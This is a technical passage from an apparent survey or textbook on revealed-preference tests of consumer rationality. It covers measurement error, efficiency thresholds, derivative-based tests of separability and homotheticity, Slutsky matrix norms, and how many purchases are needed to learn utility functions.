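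The analyst has to know σ, the standard deviation of the measurement errors, or at least be willing to assume an upper bound on it. Aguiar and Kashaev object that assuming a distribution for the errors goes against the spirit of a method that makes no assumption about the form of tastes. Other researchers look for the smallest correction that makes the data consistent with rational choice, without assuming any distribution, but then they can't control the probability of a false rejection.

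The size of the correction needed to remove a violation also depends on which records might be wrong. In the taste-change example, where a consumer with 10,000 to spend raises the share spent on the first good from a tenth to nine tenths, changing one recorded quantity by less than one unit removes the violation. But that correction slightly raises total spending, which isn't possible in a laboratory where subjects must pick a point on the budget line. There, one of the two purchases would have to shift by about 40 units of each good.

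### Tolerating a lower efficiency index

Most applied work deals with error more simply, by rejecting only consumers whose efficiency index falls below a threshold such as 0.95. The threshold is a fraction of income, not a probability like the confidence level of a statistical test.

In the two-budget example, a test with threshold e rejects a consumer whose share of spending on the cheaper good is below (2e − 1)/3 at both budgets. The table shows how lowering the threshold shrinks the set of rejected choices and reduces power against uniformly random choice.

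| Threshold | Rejected if the cheaper good's share is below | Power, one purchase at each budget | Power, ten purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 11.1% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 9.0% | 63% |
| 0.90 | 26.7% | 7.1% | 57% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 4.0% | 41% |

The shopper who spends 80 percent on the more expensive good has an index of exactly 0.8, and so fails at the first three thresholds and passes at the last.

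In return, fewer rational consumers fail by accident. Suppose the recorded amount of the cheaper good, for the consumer who buys equal quantities, has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.25 units. With ten purchases, a threshold of 0.95 lowers the chance of a false rejection from 89 percent to 13 percent. But the threshold doesn't hold that chance at any particular level. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance is 54 percent. If the standard deviation stays at 0.25 and the analyst collects 50 purchases, it is 81 percent, because more purchases mean more chances for two large errors to coincide. The same threshold is also stricter on some lists of budgets than on others, a problem Mahmood and Rehbeck try to correct.

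A threshold of exactly 1 allows no violations except those that depend on exact ties. *Revealed Rationality* proves that if prices come from independent continuous distributions, each choice depends only on its own budget, and consumers spend their whole income, then having an index of 1 is equivalent to satisfying GARP with probability one. An exact tie would require new prices at which an earlier bundle costs exactly the consumer's income, and a continuous distribution produces such prices with probability zero. The result doesn't cover fixed lists of budgets, where people who choose round numbers may well choose a bundle where two budget lines cross.

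### Errors that average out across people

Aguiar and Kashaev wanted a test that controls false rejections without assuming a distribution for the errors. They still need some restriction, because if errors can be anything, every record is consistent with rational choice, so they restrict only an average across people. For survey data, they assume that households report their total spending correctly on average, although they may overstate some goods and understate others. For experiments, they assume either that subjects' errors in carrying out their choices average zero for each good in each round, or that subjects misperceive prices but are right on average.

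The test is then whether some set of errors could both satisfy the averaging condition and make every person's corrected record rational.

1. For each person, consider all the errors that would make the corrected record satisfy the Afriat inequalities.
2. Give each person a probability distribution over those errors. A 2014 result of Susanne Schennach means that the analyst needn't search through every possible distribution. It is enough to start from one and reweight it by an exponential formula, with one adjustable number per averaging condition.
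3. Choose these numbers to bring the average error across people as close to zero as possible, relative to its sampling variation.
4. Reject if the remaining average is too large, using a chi-squared critical value with one degree of freedom per condition.

When the number of people is large, the test at the 5 percent level has at most about a 5 percent chance of a false rejection. Under some technical conditions, its power approaches 100 percent as that number grows, against any population that violates the averaging condition.

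The averaging condition may rule out very little, though. Suppose every subject in an experiment records the violating pair, 2 units of the cheaper good at each budget. The subjects could still all be rational, with slips that average zero. Half might have meant to buy 3.5 units of the cheaper good at the first budget and 0.5 at the second, and the other half the reverse, which makes the average intended purchase 2 units at both budgets. The test can reject rational choice only if the average recorded amounts at the two budgets add up to less than 10/3, as they would if everybody spent 90 percent on the more expensive good.

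Few people would believe that every subject slipped by 1.5 units and the results were all identical. If the analyst also assumes that no slip exceeds one unit, the violating pair again refutes rational choice, because the intended amounts could be at most 3. Aguiar and Kashaev acknowledge that an averaging condition alone may give too little power, and they recommend collecting more information about the errors.

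They checked some of their assumptions against outside data. In an experiment by Vered Kurtz-David and colleagues, 23 subjects tried to click on a visible target on a budget line in each of 27 trials. The average miss did not differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level for every good and trial except one.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied the test to two data sets. The first was a panel survey of Spanish households, which they used to test a stricter model in which a person plans spending over time with one stable utility function and a constant discount rate. The exact test rejects this model for people living alone, but Aguiar and Kashaev could not reject it for this group after allowing for misreported consumption. They still rejected it for couples, and they attribute the difference to the problem of combining two people's preferences.

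The second was a laboratory experiment by David Ahn and colleagues, in which most subjects fail GARP. The test strongly rejects utility maximisation if the only errors allowed are mistakes in carrying out a choice, but not if subjects may misperceive prices instead. The result for the same purchases therefore depends on where the analyst thinks the errors are. The test also applies to a population, so a failure to reject is little evidence about any one subject.

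*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2018) deals with sampling error, which arises when a survey observes different households each year. In the two-budget example, if everyone is rational and tastes stay the same, the shares of households that spend less than a third on whichever good is cheaper at each budget can't add up to more than 1. British survey data on five goods violate restrictions of this kind, but chance differences between samples could explain the violations.

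### When "almost" implies "near"

Tolerating small violations means assuming that a person who nearly satisfies an axiom behaves nearly as the exact model predicts. Chambers and Echenique (2025) prove statements of this form for several models in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*.

The motivating case is a famous puzzle about lotteries. Most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Expected utility doesn't allow this combination, because the second pair of lotteries is the first with every probability of winning cut to a quarter. Under a standard formula that explains these choices by distorted probabilities, raising the 25 percent to 25.3 percent is enough to remove the pattern, so the violation is small when measured in probability.

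Under the independence axiom of expected utility, if two lotteries are equally good, mixing each with a third in the same proportion leaves them equally good. Chambers and Echenique let the two proportions differ by up to ε. If a person's preferences satisfy this weaker axiom everywhere, some utility function describes them exactly and lies within n²ε of an expected-utility function, where n is the number of prizes. Both functions run from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. With three prizes and ε = 0.02, the gap is less than 0.18. For a similar axiom about lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries, the bound falls to (n − 1)ε, or 0.04 in this example.

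A comparable result holds for discounting. The exact model requires a given delay to have the same effect whenever it starts. If a person's preferences break this rule by at most a factor of 1 + ε, their discount factors stay within a factor of about 1 + ε of constant-rate discounting at every date.

Preferences that almost satisfy expected utility aren't always close to an expected-utility function. When people choose bets with unknown odds, closeness depends on how violations grow with the stakes. Under max–min expected utility, where a person judges each bet by its worst average payoff, multiplying the stakes by ten also multiplies the violation by ten, so no expected-utility function stays within a fixed distance of the person's preferences. In two other models, where violations fade as the stakes rise, the distance is never more than one unit of money.

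All of these theorems assume complete and transitive preferences, so they don't apply to a consumer who violates GARP. Chambers and Echenique point out that the literature on the efficiency index hasn't formally linked a small measured violation to closeness to a rational consumer. The taste-change example suggests why such a link would need care. Its efficiency index is about 0.992, well above any usual threshold, yet the nearest consistent purchases on the budget lines are about 40 units away.

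## Tests built from derivatives of demand

Computing time, like measurement error, is a reason to use a test that sometimes rejects a consumer who satisfies the model. Federico Echenique showed in 2014 that testing exactly for weak separability, where tastes split into separate groups of goods, is NP-hard, and Laurens Cherchye and colleagues did the same in 2015. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every list of observations, and such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems.

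Separability is hard to test exactly because the analyst doesn't observe how much utility the consumer gets from each group of goods. An exact test has to find values for these utilities that satisfy one set of inequalities within a group and another set across groups, and changing a value to satisfy the first set can violate the second. The test can reject separability only after ruling out every separable utility function. Gauthier and colleagues propose a test that examines only one utility function that fits the data.

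### One fitted function and a threshold

Let 𝒢 again be the set of choice functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, and let ℱ be the subset of 𝒢 that satisfies the model. A functional restriction is a rule R that assigns a nonnegative number to each function in 𝒢, and exactly zero to the members of ℱ.

That definition alone is too weak for a test. Suppose R is 0 inside the model and 1 everywhere else. A fitted function that misses the model by a hair then scores 1, so a test that rejects at 1 could reject nearly every consumer who satisfies the model. Or suppose R is the distance from the model multiplied by an unknown constant. A score of 0.01 could then mean a small departure or a huge one. Gauthier and colleagues therefore require two conditions:

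- **Uniform continuity:** if two choice functions have a mean error below ε, their scores differ by less than γ(ε), where γ(ε) shrinks to zero with ε.
- **Regularity:** any choice function more than ε from the model scores more than λ(ε), where λ is an increasing function that the analyst can compute.

Algorithm 1 then works as follows.

1. Choose ε and δ, and a number t large enough that λ(ε) is more than twice γ(ε/t).
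2. Collect enough purchases that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in 𝒢 that fits them has a mean error below ε/t.
3. Pick any function in 𝒢 that fits, and compute its score.
4. Reject the model if the score is above γ(ε/t).

Theorem 4.1 states that this test rejects a consumer who satisfies the model with probability at most δ, and a consumer more than ε from the model with probability at least 1 − δ.

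The proof starts with a sample on which every fitting function is within ε/t of the truth. If the consumer satisfies the model, the true score is zero, so the fitted score is below γ(ε/t) and the test accepts. If the consumer is more than ε away from the model, the true score is at least λ(ε), so the fitted score is above λ(ε) − γ(ε/t). This is more than γ(ε/t) by the choice of t, so the test rejects. Such a sample occurs with probability at least 1 − δ. As with the power guarantee for revealed-preference tests, the sample size has to be large enough for every fitting function.

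The simplest example of R is the mean distance from the model. Then γ(ε) and λ(ε) both equal ε, and any t above 2 works. In the earlier example with two goods, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the purchases must determine the choice function to within 0.05. By the covering argument, this takes about 2.7 million purchases, eight times as many as the exact test's guarantee requires.

False rejections occur because step 3 lets the analyst pick any fitting function. If the analyst instead picked the one with the lowest score, a consumer who satisfies the model would never fail, because the consumer's own choice function fits and scores zero. Power would be just as high, since on a good sample every fitting function scores above the threshold when the consumer is far from the model. The analyst accepts a positive size to avoid searching through all the fitting functions.

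### Weak separability with three goods

Let good 1 be tea, good 2 sugar and good 3 bread, and suppose tea forms one group and the other two goods form another. If tastes are separable in this way, the price of tea affects sugar and bread only by changing how much money goes to their group. After compensation, a change in the price of tea must therefore move sugar and bread in the same ratio as extra income does. In terms of the Slutsky matrix S, whose entries are the compensated price effects, the restriction is

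S₁₂ × ∂x₃/∂I − S₁₃ × ∂x₂/∂I = 0

at every budget. The general version, for two groups of any size, rests on a 1964 theorem of Steven Goldman and Hirofumi Uzawa. It requires that extra income change purchases of at least one good in each group.

A Cobb–Douglas consumer with budget shares α₁, α₂ and α₃ satisfies the restriction. Both products equal α₁α₂α₃I/(p₁p₂p₃).

A consumer who likes sugar mainly in tea might have utility ln(x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)) + ln x₃, and would then spend half of income on bread and half on tea and sugar. With an income of 4 and all prices at 1, this consumer buys one unit of tea, one of sugar and two of bread. An extra unit of income adds 0.25 units of sugar and 0.5 of bread, so if sugar and bread were separable from tea, a compensated rise in the price of tea would raise bread twice as much as sugar. Instead it raises bread by 0.5 units per unit of price and leaves sugar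 unchanged, because the consumer wants less sugar when drinking less tea, and this offsets the substitution from tea to sugar. The left side of the restriction is 0 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, so sugar and bread are not separable from tea. If tea and sugar form one group and bread the other, the matching expression is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0, as separability requires.

To get a single score, the analyst averages the size of the left side over budgets drawn from μ. No step is computationally hard, but the slopes have to come from a function fitted to purchases.

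The same slopes also give restrictions for other models. Two goods are gross complements if raising the price of one lowers purchases of the other, and net complements if this still holds after the consumer is compensated for the price increase. Gauthier and colleagues score a claim of complementarity by the positive part of the price effect, so the score is zero unless the effect is positive. In the example, tea and sugar are gross complements, with a price effect of −0.25, but the compensated effect is exactly zero.

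Gauthier and colleagues also derive a restriction for betweenness, a generalisation of expected utility in which indifference curves between lotteries are straight lines but needn't be parallel. The payoff bought in a third state can then depend only on the payoffs bought in the first two states and on the relative prices of the second and third states. If prices and income change in a way that leaves these four quantities the same, the third payoff must stay the same too. Some consumers outside the betweenness class also satisfy this restriction. A test needs at least five states, because with three or four the restriction rules out almost nothing. Once the four quantities are fixed, all prices and income can only change in the same proportion, and no rational consumer responds to that.

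### Close choices can have very different slopes

Theorem 4.1 requires that two choice functions get similar scores if the mean error between them is small. For the restrictions built from derivatives, Gauthier and colleagues rely on their Proposition 6, which doesn't prove this. It shows that slopes are close on average, but only by assuming that the choices and their slopes are close at every budget. For second derivatives, it assumes that those are close too. A large sample guarantees only that the choices are close.

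Suppose prices lie between 1 and 2 and income I is at least 1. One consumer spends half of income on each good. Another buys 0.001 × sin(200 I/p₂) more units of the first good and spends the rest of income on the second. Both maximise utility at these budgets, and their bundles are never more than 0.0023 units apart. Yet their responses to income for the first good differ by as much as 0.2 units per unit of income, which is large given that the first consumer's response is at most 0.5. Changing 0.001 to 0.0001 and 200 to 2000 brings the bundles ten times closer, but the income responses still differ by as much as 0.2. So no function γ that shrinks to zero with the distance between bundles can bound the difference in income responses for all such pairs.

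This can make the test reject a true hypothesis far more often than its stated size. The first consumer has homothetic tastes, but an analyst could fit those purchases exactly with a wavy function, test its slopes, and reject homotheticity.

A limit on second derivatives solves this problem for restrictions that use first derivatives, because small errors in the choices then imply small errors in the slopes. A wave of height a and frequency k has a slope of up to ak and a second derivative of up to ak², so its slope is at most the square root of the height times the maximum second derivative. An inequality that goes back to Edmund Landau gives the same bound, up to a constant, for any smooth difference between two functions. If no second derivative exceeds M, a mean error of ε in the choices therefore allows a mean error in the slopes of at most order √(Mε). The analyst must also fit only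 functions that respect M, and μ must spread probability over the whole range of budgets, since otherwise the data give no information about slopes in the gaps.

Estimating slopes therefore takes far more data than estimating choices. Halving the error in the slopes means cutting the error in the choices to a quarter, which by the covering argument requires 256 times as many purchases when there are three goods. The separability test avoids a search that may take too long, but the sample it needs grows exponentially with the number of goods. M, like L, is an assumption that no finite list of purchases can confirm.

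Regularity is also unproved for these restrictions. With suitable limits on higher derivatives, a compactness argument shows that some λ exists, but the algorithm needs the value of λ to set t.

### Demand that is linear in income but not proportional to it

Gauthier and colleagues test for homotheticity using the second derivative of demand with respect to income. In Proposition 1, they claim that tastes are homothetic exactly when this derivative is zero, so that purchases at fixed prices follow a straight line as income rises. Homothetic tastes do imply a zero second derivative, because a homothetic consumer who gets twice the income buys twice the bundle, but a zero second derivative does not imply homothetic tastes.

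The utility ½ ln(x₁ + 1) + ½ ln(x₂ + 1) shows that demand can be linear in income over a range of incomes even when tastes are not homothetic. At prices (1, 2), the consumer buys (2, 0.5) with an income of 3 and (3.5, 1.25) with an income of 6. Between these incomes, each extra unit of income adds 0.5 units of the first good and 0.25 of the second, so the second derivative of demand with respect to income is zero. With homothetic tastes, doubling two bundles would not change which one the consumer prefers. This consumer prefers (2, 0.5) to (1.75, 0.625), which also costs 3, but prefers (3.5, 1.25) to (4, 1), which also costs 6.

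The proof wrongly extends the straight line to an income of zero. Only the empty bundle is affordable there, so the line would have to pass through the origin. But the paper's range of incomes excludes zero, and the line can bend below that range. This consumer buys none of the second good when income is 1 or less.

A test based on the second derivative would give this consumer a score of zero at any sample size. But if incomes of 3 and 6 are equally likely, any demand proportional to income differs from these purchases by at least 0.14 units on average. Many tastes produce straight-line responses to income. W. M. Gorman described the whole family in 1961, and homothetic tastes are only part of it.

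The condition that works is

x = I × ∂x/∂I.

The condition implies that x/I does not change with income, so at given prices, purchases of each good are a fixed multiple of income. In the counterexample at income 3, income times the derivative of x with respect to income is 3 × (0.5, 0.25) = (1.5, 0.75), which differs from the actual purchases of (2, 0.5). The condition is also easier to estimate because it uses only first derivatives. To halve the error in a second derivative, with a limit on third derivatives, the analyst has to cut the error in the choices to an eighth. With three goods, that takes 4,096 times as many purchases, compared with 256 times as many for a first derivative.

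The analyst can also avoid slopes by comparing purchases at two incomes. Suppose half the budgets have an income of 3 and half an income of 6, with prices drawn in the same way for both. Let R be the average distance between the bundle at 6 and twice the bundle at 3, at the same prices. If two choice functions differ by ε on average, their values of R differ by at most 4ε, even if their derivatives are unbounded. This version tests proportionality only between those two incomes, but it rejects the counterexample.

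### Intervals for welfare changes

The same reasoning gives confidence intervals. Let R now be any number that depends on the choice function in a uniformly continuous way, such as the cost to the consumer of a price rise. By Theorem 4.2, if the sample is large enough to learn the choice function to within ε with probability 1 − δ, then for any function x that fits the data, the interval from R(x) − γ(ε) to R(x) + γ(ε) contains the true value of R with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds at that sample size, not only in the limit.

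Gauthier and colleagues use the example of the income a consumer needs after a price change to be as well off as before. They call this the equivalent variation, though textbooks usually call it the compensating variation. Jerry Hausman showed in 1981 how to compute it from demand. As the price rises in small steps, each step requires extra income equal to the size of the step times the quantity the consumer currently buys.

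This calculation uses quantities rather than slopes, so it tolerates errors much better than the separability test does. For example, suppose a consumer with an income of 1 spends half of it on each good, and the price of the first good rises from 1 to 2. The true compensation is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If the fitted quantities are off by at most 0.05 units throughout the price change, and an extra unit of income changes purchases of the first good by at most one unit, the computed compensation is off by at most 0.05 × (e − 1), or about 0.09.

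The theorem measures average error over budgets, but compensation depends on demand along one particular path. With two goods, L = 1 and prices uniform between 1 and 2, a mean error of 0.001 guarantees only that the gap at each budget is below about 0.25 units. By the covering argument, getting the mean error that low could take 340 billion purchases. Bounding the gap at every budget directly works better. With about 34,000 uniformly drawn budgets, there is a 90 percent probability that every possible budget lies within 0.025 of an observed one, and then any two functions that fit the data are within 0.05 of each other everywhere.

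The compensation is well defined only for a rational consumer. If the Slutsky matrix isn't symmetric and two prices change, the total compensation depends on which price the analyst changes first.

### The size of a Slutsky violation

The derivatives can also be used to measure how far a consumer is from rational choice. Aguiar and Serrano (2014), in *Slutsky Matrix Norms and the Size of Bounded Rationality*, assume the demand function is fully known. Finding the nearest rational demand would mean solving a large system of partial differential equations, so at each budget they instead find the smallest correction to the Slutsky matrix that gives it the properties rational choice requires.

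1. Average the matrix with its transpose. The part this removes measures the asymmetry.
2. Add the smallest symmetric correction that makes the matrix times the price vector equal zero. For a consumer who spends all available income, a correction is necessary only if a proportional change in all prices and income affects purchases, which economists call money illusion.
3. Split the result into its eigenvectors and drop those with positive eigenvalues. In those directions, purchases rise with prices even after compensation.

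The measure is the Frobenius norm of the total correction, taken over all budgets. Its square is the sum of the squared norms of the three parts, so an analyst can see which property fails most. In the published version of *Slutsky matrix norms*, Aguiar and Serrano (2017) attribute asymmetry to inattention to changes in purchasing power. The deviation in Gauthier and colleagues' simulations is only the asymmetry part.

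The smooth shopper, who spends the share p₁²/(p₁² + p₂²) of income on the first good, has no asymmetry and no money illusion. At prices (1, 2) and income 10, the Slutsky matrix has 1.6 and 0.4 on the diagonal and −0.8 off it. After compensation, a higher price for the first good therefore raises purchases of it by 1.6 units per unit of price. The matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the third step removes the whole matrix, and the norm of the part removed is 2. The zero matrix that remains belongs to a consumer who always buys the goods in fixed proportions.

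Aguiar and Serrano also prove that for every ε there is a δ such that a norm below δ guarantees a rational demand within ε. This is Gauthier and colleagues' regularity condition, except that the proof gives no way to compute δ. The proof also assumes that the set of possible demands is compact when distance includes slopes. The 2014 paper derives this from bounds on demand and its first derivatives, but the fast, low waves satisfy such bounds and their slopes do not converge. A bound on second derivatives would repair the argument.

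Aguiar and Serrano (2018), in *Classifying bounded rationality in limited data sets*, adapt the measure to a finite list of purchases by taking the smallest norm among all smooth demand functions that pass through the observed points. This minimum never exceeds the true consumer's norm, and it is zero exactly when the data satisfy the strong axiom. If two purchases contradict each other, the Slutsky matrix of every fitting function must have positive eigenvalues somewhere. If the only violations are strict cycles of three or more purchases, as with the three-good consumer in the first section, the Slutsky matrix of every fitting function must be asymmetric somewhere.

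The equivalence with the strong axiom holds only if the set of demands has no tight limit on slopes. For example, the purchases (2, 4) and (8, 1.5), both at prices (1, 2), satisfy the axiom, but no rational demand with a Lipschitz constant of 15 or less fits them, so the smallest norm under that limit is positive.

In simulations, Aguiar and Serrano use a three-good demand with a parameter c. The demand is rational when c = 0 and moves further from rationality as c increases. They search among piecewise polynomials that fit the data. The table gives the squared norm they found with polynomials of degree 5.

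| Purchases | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.487 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.0239 | 0.5122 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0241 | 0.5105 |
| True value | 0 | 0.0241 | 0.511 |

The estimates are close to the true values even with 20 purchases. But the rational consumer gets a small positive score, because the search covers only some of the functions that fit the data and approximates the average over budgets. Rejecting at any positive score would reject this consumer, so in practice the test needs a threshold, as Algorithm 1 does.

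Aguiar and Serrano also compare the norm with the efficiency index. At c = 20 the index is still 0.965, which many analysts would accept as near-rational, while the squared norm is about 19,600. They warn that a high index can hide large errors in predicting how the consumer responds to prices. The example is extreme, though, because at equal prices this consumer spends ten times their income on the third good and buys negative amounts of the other two. The prices also vary by only about 5 percent, so any bundle costs nearly the same at every budget, and almost anyone with ordinary purchases would have a high index.

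Quantities in real data also contain errors. Aguiar and Serrano (2015), in *Slutsky Matrix Norms and Revealed Preference Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, extend the measure to noisy demand and derive a test whose large-sample distribution follows from that of the demand estimate. They also apply their methods to the experiment by David Ahn and colleagues, which had 50 budgets per subject, and find that failures of symmetry are more common than violations of the weak axiom.

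## Fewer observations from stronger assumptions or chosen prices

With four goods, the learning bound for smooth demand requires millions of purchases, because a limit on how fast choices change still allows a very wide range of choice functions. An analyst who assumes a formula for the consumer's utility has only a few numbers to estimate, so a few hundred purchases can be enough.

### Linear utility

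Under linear utility, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, a unit of good i is worth aᵢ whatever else the consumer buys. Zadimoghaddam and Roth studied a consumer with linear utility who can buy at most one unit of each good. This consumer buys goods in descending order of value per unit of money, aᵢ/pᵢ, until the income runs out, and so buys a fraction of a unit of at most one good.

To predict such a consumer, the analyst needs only the ratios between the values. If the consumer buys more of good i than of good j, then good i has at least as much value relative to its price, so aᵢ/aⱼ is at least pᵢ/pⱼ. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for every ratio and tightens them with each purchase.

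Suppose the consumer has 3 to spend at prices (3, 2) and buys one unit of the first good. The first good must then be worth at least 1.5 times as much to the consumer as the second. Later, with 2 to spend at prices (2, 1), the consumer buys one unit of the second good and half a unit of the first, so the first good is worth at most twice as much as the second. The analyst can predict the purchase at any budget where the first good costs less than 1.5 times or more than twice as much as the second, because every ratio of values between 1.5 and 2 gives the same prediction there.

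The sample size follows from an argument in which δ is both the allowed error rate and the allowed chance of failure. For each pair of the d goods, one range of relative prices lies just below the true ratio and is wide enough that a random budget sets a lower limit inside it with probability δ/d². A matching range for upper limits lies just above the ratio. After d² ln(d²/δ)/δ purchases, the chance that any of these ranges still contains no limit is at most δ. Otherwise, a new budget falls between the limits of some pair with probability at most δ. The formula has no unstated constant, so four goods and δ = 0.1 require 812 purchases.

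Zadimoghaddam and Roth showed only that the sample must grow at least in proportion to d, leaving open whether it must grow like d or d². Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) settled the question in favour of d in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*. Their algorithm looks for lists of values under which each chosen bundle is worth more in total than every rival that uses up the income and includes at most one partly bought good. Among these lists, it picks the one with the widest margin. This is quick to compute because the closest rival always differs from the best bundle by moving money from one good to one other.

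The widest-margin list depends on only about d of the purchases. The others act as a check, since a list fitted to a handful of purchases that also gets hundreds of others right is unlikely to be wrong often. Up to constants, the sample complexity is at most

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

and at least ((d − 1) + ln(1/δ))/ε. With the constants set to 1, four goods and ε = δ = 0.1, these come to about 115 and 53 purchases. With 20 goods, the upper bound is about 480, compared with 33,000 for the pairwise algorithm.

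The lower bound comes from a set of budgets in which the consumer has an income of 1. At each budget, the first good and exactly one other cost 1, and the rest cost 10. The consumer buys whichever of the two cheaper goods is worth more to them. With four goods there are three such budgets, and the choice at one gives no information about the choices at the others. If μ seldom draws these budgets, the analyst needs many observations to see enough of them, which gives the 1/ε in the bound.

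### Other formulas

Balcan and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of utility. Under piecewise-linear utility, the value of an extra unit of each good falls in steps. Under CES (constant elasticity of substitution) utility, the consumer maximises (Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one good replaces another. Linear utility is the case ρ = 1, and Cobb–Douglas utility is the limit as ρ goes to 0. Under the third kind, the consumer always wants the goods in fixed proportions. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and n is the number of binary digits needed to write each value.

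| Utility | Purchases at random budgets | Purchases at chosen budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | nd |
| Piecewise linear, up to κ steps per good | κd/ε, if the analyst knows the step lengths | nκd |
| CES | d/ε, if the analyst knows ρ | 2 |
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 |

The CES figure for random budgets results mostly from the limit of one unit per good. When ρ is known and below 1, a single purchase reveals all the relative values, provided the consumer buys less than a full unit of every good. If the consumer buys a full unit of some good, the purchase reveals only a bound on that good's value.

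Zadimoghaddam and Roth also drop the formula and assume only that utility is a sum of separate concave functions, one per good, whose slopes don't change too fast. They divide each good's quantity into k steps and track limits on the ratios of marginal values at the grid points. For d goods, this raises the number of unknowns from d to d(k + 2), and the sample grows with the square of that number. With four goods, ten steps, δ = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, the sample is about 230,000 purchases.

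### Wrong bundles and wrong distances

In these papers ε is the probability of predicting the wrong bundle (strictly, one the consumer values differently), whereas in the power guarantees it is an average distance between bundles. If an analyst's estimate of a CES consumer's values is slightly off, nearly every predicted bundle is slightly wrong, so the probability of error is close to 100 percent even if the predicted and chosen bundles are only a thousandth of a unit apart.

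With four goods and at most one unit of each, two bundles are never more than 2 units apart, so an error rate of ε means a mean error of at most 2ε. To guarantee a mean error of at most 0.1, the analyst needs an error rate of 0.05, which raises the number of required purchases from 115 to about 290.

Linear consumers switch abruptly from one good to another, like the shopper who buys whichever salt is cheaper, so they aren't a special case of the smooth consumers in the earlier theorems.

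### Why this doesn't help a test of rationality

All the consumers in these classes are rational. The power guarantee of Gauthier and colleagues covers consumers who belong to the class the analyst has assumed but are far from every rational demand in it, and a class of only linear utilities contains no such consumers. The assumption that makes 115 purchases enough therefore already implies that the consumer is rational, which is what the test was meant to determine.

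The small class does help in a test of linear utility itself. For m budgets and four goods, the number of different lists of predictions that linear utilities can make grows only with the cube of m, while the chance that a badly wrong list matches all m purchases shrinks exponentially. By a standard argument in learning theory, about 850 purchases then give 90 percent power against any consumer, rational or not, whom every linear utility would mispredict at more than a tenth of budgets. This number doesn't depend on how varied these consumers are. The same argument fails for rational demand as a whole, because on nested budgets the number of possible lists doubles with every purchase.

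Rejecting linear utility is not evidence of irrationality, though. A consumer who always spends half of their income on each good is rational. At prices (1, 2) this consumer buys some of both goods, which a consumer with linear utility and little to spend would do only if the second good were worth exactly twice as much to them as the first. At prices (2, 1) it would have to be worth exactly half as much. These two purchases therefore refute linear utility, but this consumer's choices would never violate GARP, however many we observed.

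Balcan and colleagues allow for some irrationality. If the consumer follows a linear utility at all but a fraction η of budgets, their method still predicts choices with an error rate of at most η + ε, though the number of observations needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. But the exceptions could just as well come from a rational consumer whose utility isn't linear.

### Choosing prices after seeing earlier answers

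A shop can experiment with its prices. To compare two goods, the analyst makes all the others prohibitively expensive and gives the consumer too little income to buy a whole unit of either. A consumer with linear utility then spends everything on the good with more value per unit of money, so each purchase shows whether the ratio of the two goods' values is above or below the ratio of their prices.

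Suppose the second good is worth 1.7 times the first to a consumer, and the analyst knows only that this ratio is between 0 and 2. At prices (1, 1) the consumer buys the second good, so the ratio is above 1. At (1, 1.5) the consumer buys it again, so the ratio is above 1.5. At (1, 1.75) the consumer switches to the first good, so the ratio is between 1.5 and 1.75. Each observation halves the range, and ten observations reduce its width to about 0.002.

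Balcan and colleagues assume that each value is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have at most n binary digits, so the search ends at the exact value. It takes at most about 4n purchases per ratio. With ten digits and four goods, this is roughly 120 purchases, about as many as the random-budget bound requires, but the analyst learns every value exactly. For piecewise-linear utility, a second search over income finds where each step ends.

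The analyst can choose the prices for a CES consumer's two purchases in advance, setting them all to 1 for the first purchase and to 1, 2, 3 and so on for the second. Suppose a consumer buys equal amounts of two goods at prices (1, 1). If the second good's price doubles and the consumer then buys half as much of it as of the first good, ρ is 0. If the consumer buys a quarter as much, ρ is 0.5. Once the analyst knows ρ, they can calculate the goods' relative values from the first purchase.

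Gauthier and colleagues cite these results in an appendix and conclude that choosing prices adaptively removes the dependence on ε. For linear utility, however, the number of observations still depends on ε through n, the number of digits. They interpret n as the fineness of an approximation, and halving the error takes one more digit. The number of observations therefore grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, which is a large improvement. A narrow range for the ratio also doesn't guarantee good predictions. If μ draws relative prices only between 1.69 and 1.71, an analyst who has narrowed the ratio to that range still can't predict any purchase.

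The gain also holds only for the assumed formulas, so it isn't a gain in power to detect irrational consumers. Choosing budgets does help to test rationality, as the sequential maximum power path showed, but these bounds don't measure how much.

### Consumers who want only a few goods

In *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, Zhang and Conitzer (2020) consider a shopper who wants at most k of the n goods on sale, has no income limit, and buys the goods with the largest positive gaps between value and price. Each value is a whole number from 0 to W.

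If k is 1, the analyst could make all but one good too expensive and find each good's value by binary search. With 1,024 goods and values up to about 1,000, that takes ten purchases per good, or about 10,000 in total. This is inefficient because each purchase gives only a yes-or-no answer about one good, while a choice among all 1,024 could reveal more.

The better method first finds the value of one reference good and prices it just below that value, so the shopper always gains the same small amount by buying it. It then prices every other good near the top of its possible range.

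- If the shopper buys the reference good, every other good must be worth less than its price (give or take the small gain). All the ranges shrink, but in this example only by about 1 percent each.
- If the shopper buys a different good, that good must be worth more than its price, and its range shrinks to about 1 percent of its former width.

The analyst gains roughly the same amount of information either way. Up to smaller terms, the method takes (n ln W)/(k ln(n/k)) + n/k purchases, or about 2,000 in the example.

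Two arguments show that no method can do much better. First, learning 1,024 values of ten binary digits each takes 10,240 digits, and each choice among 1,024 goods supplies at most ten, so at least about 1,000 purchases are necessary. Second, suppose the shopper values every good at 1 except one that is worthless. Each purchase may rule out only k goods as the worthless one, so finding it requires about n/k purchases. Each argument gives a lower bound that matches one of the two terms, so the method is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

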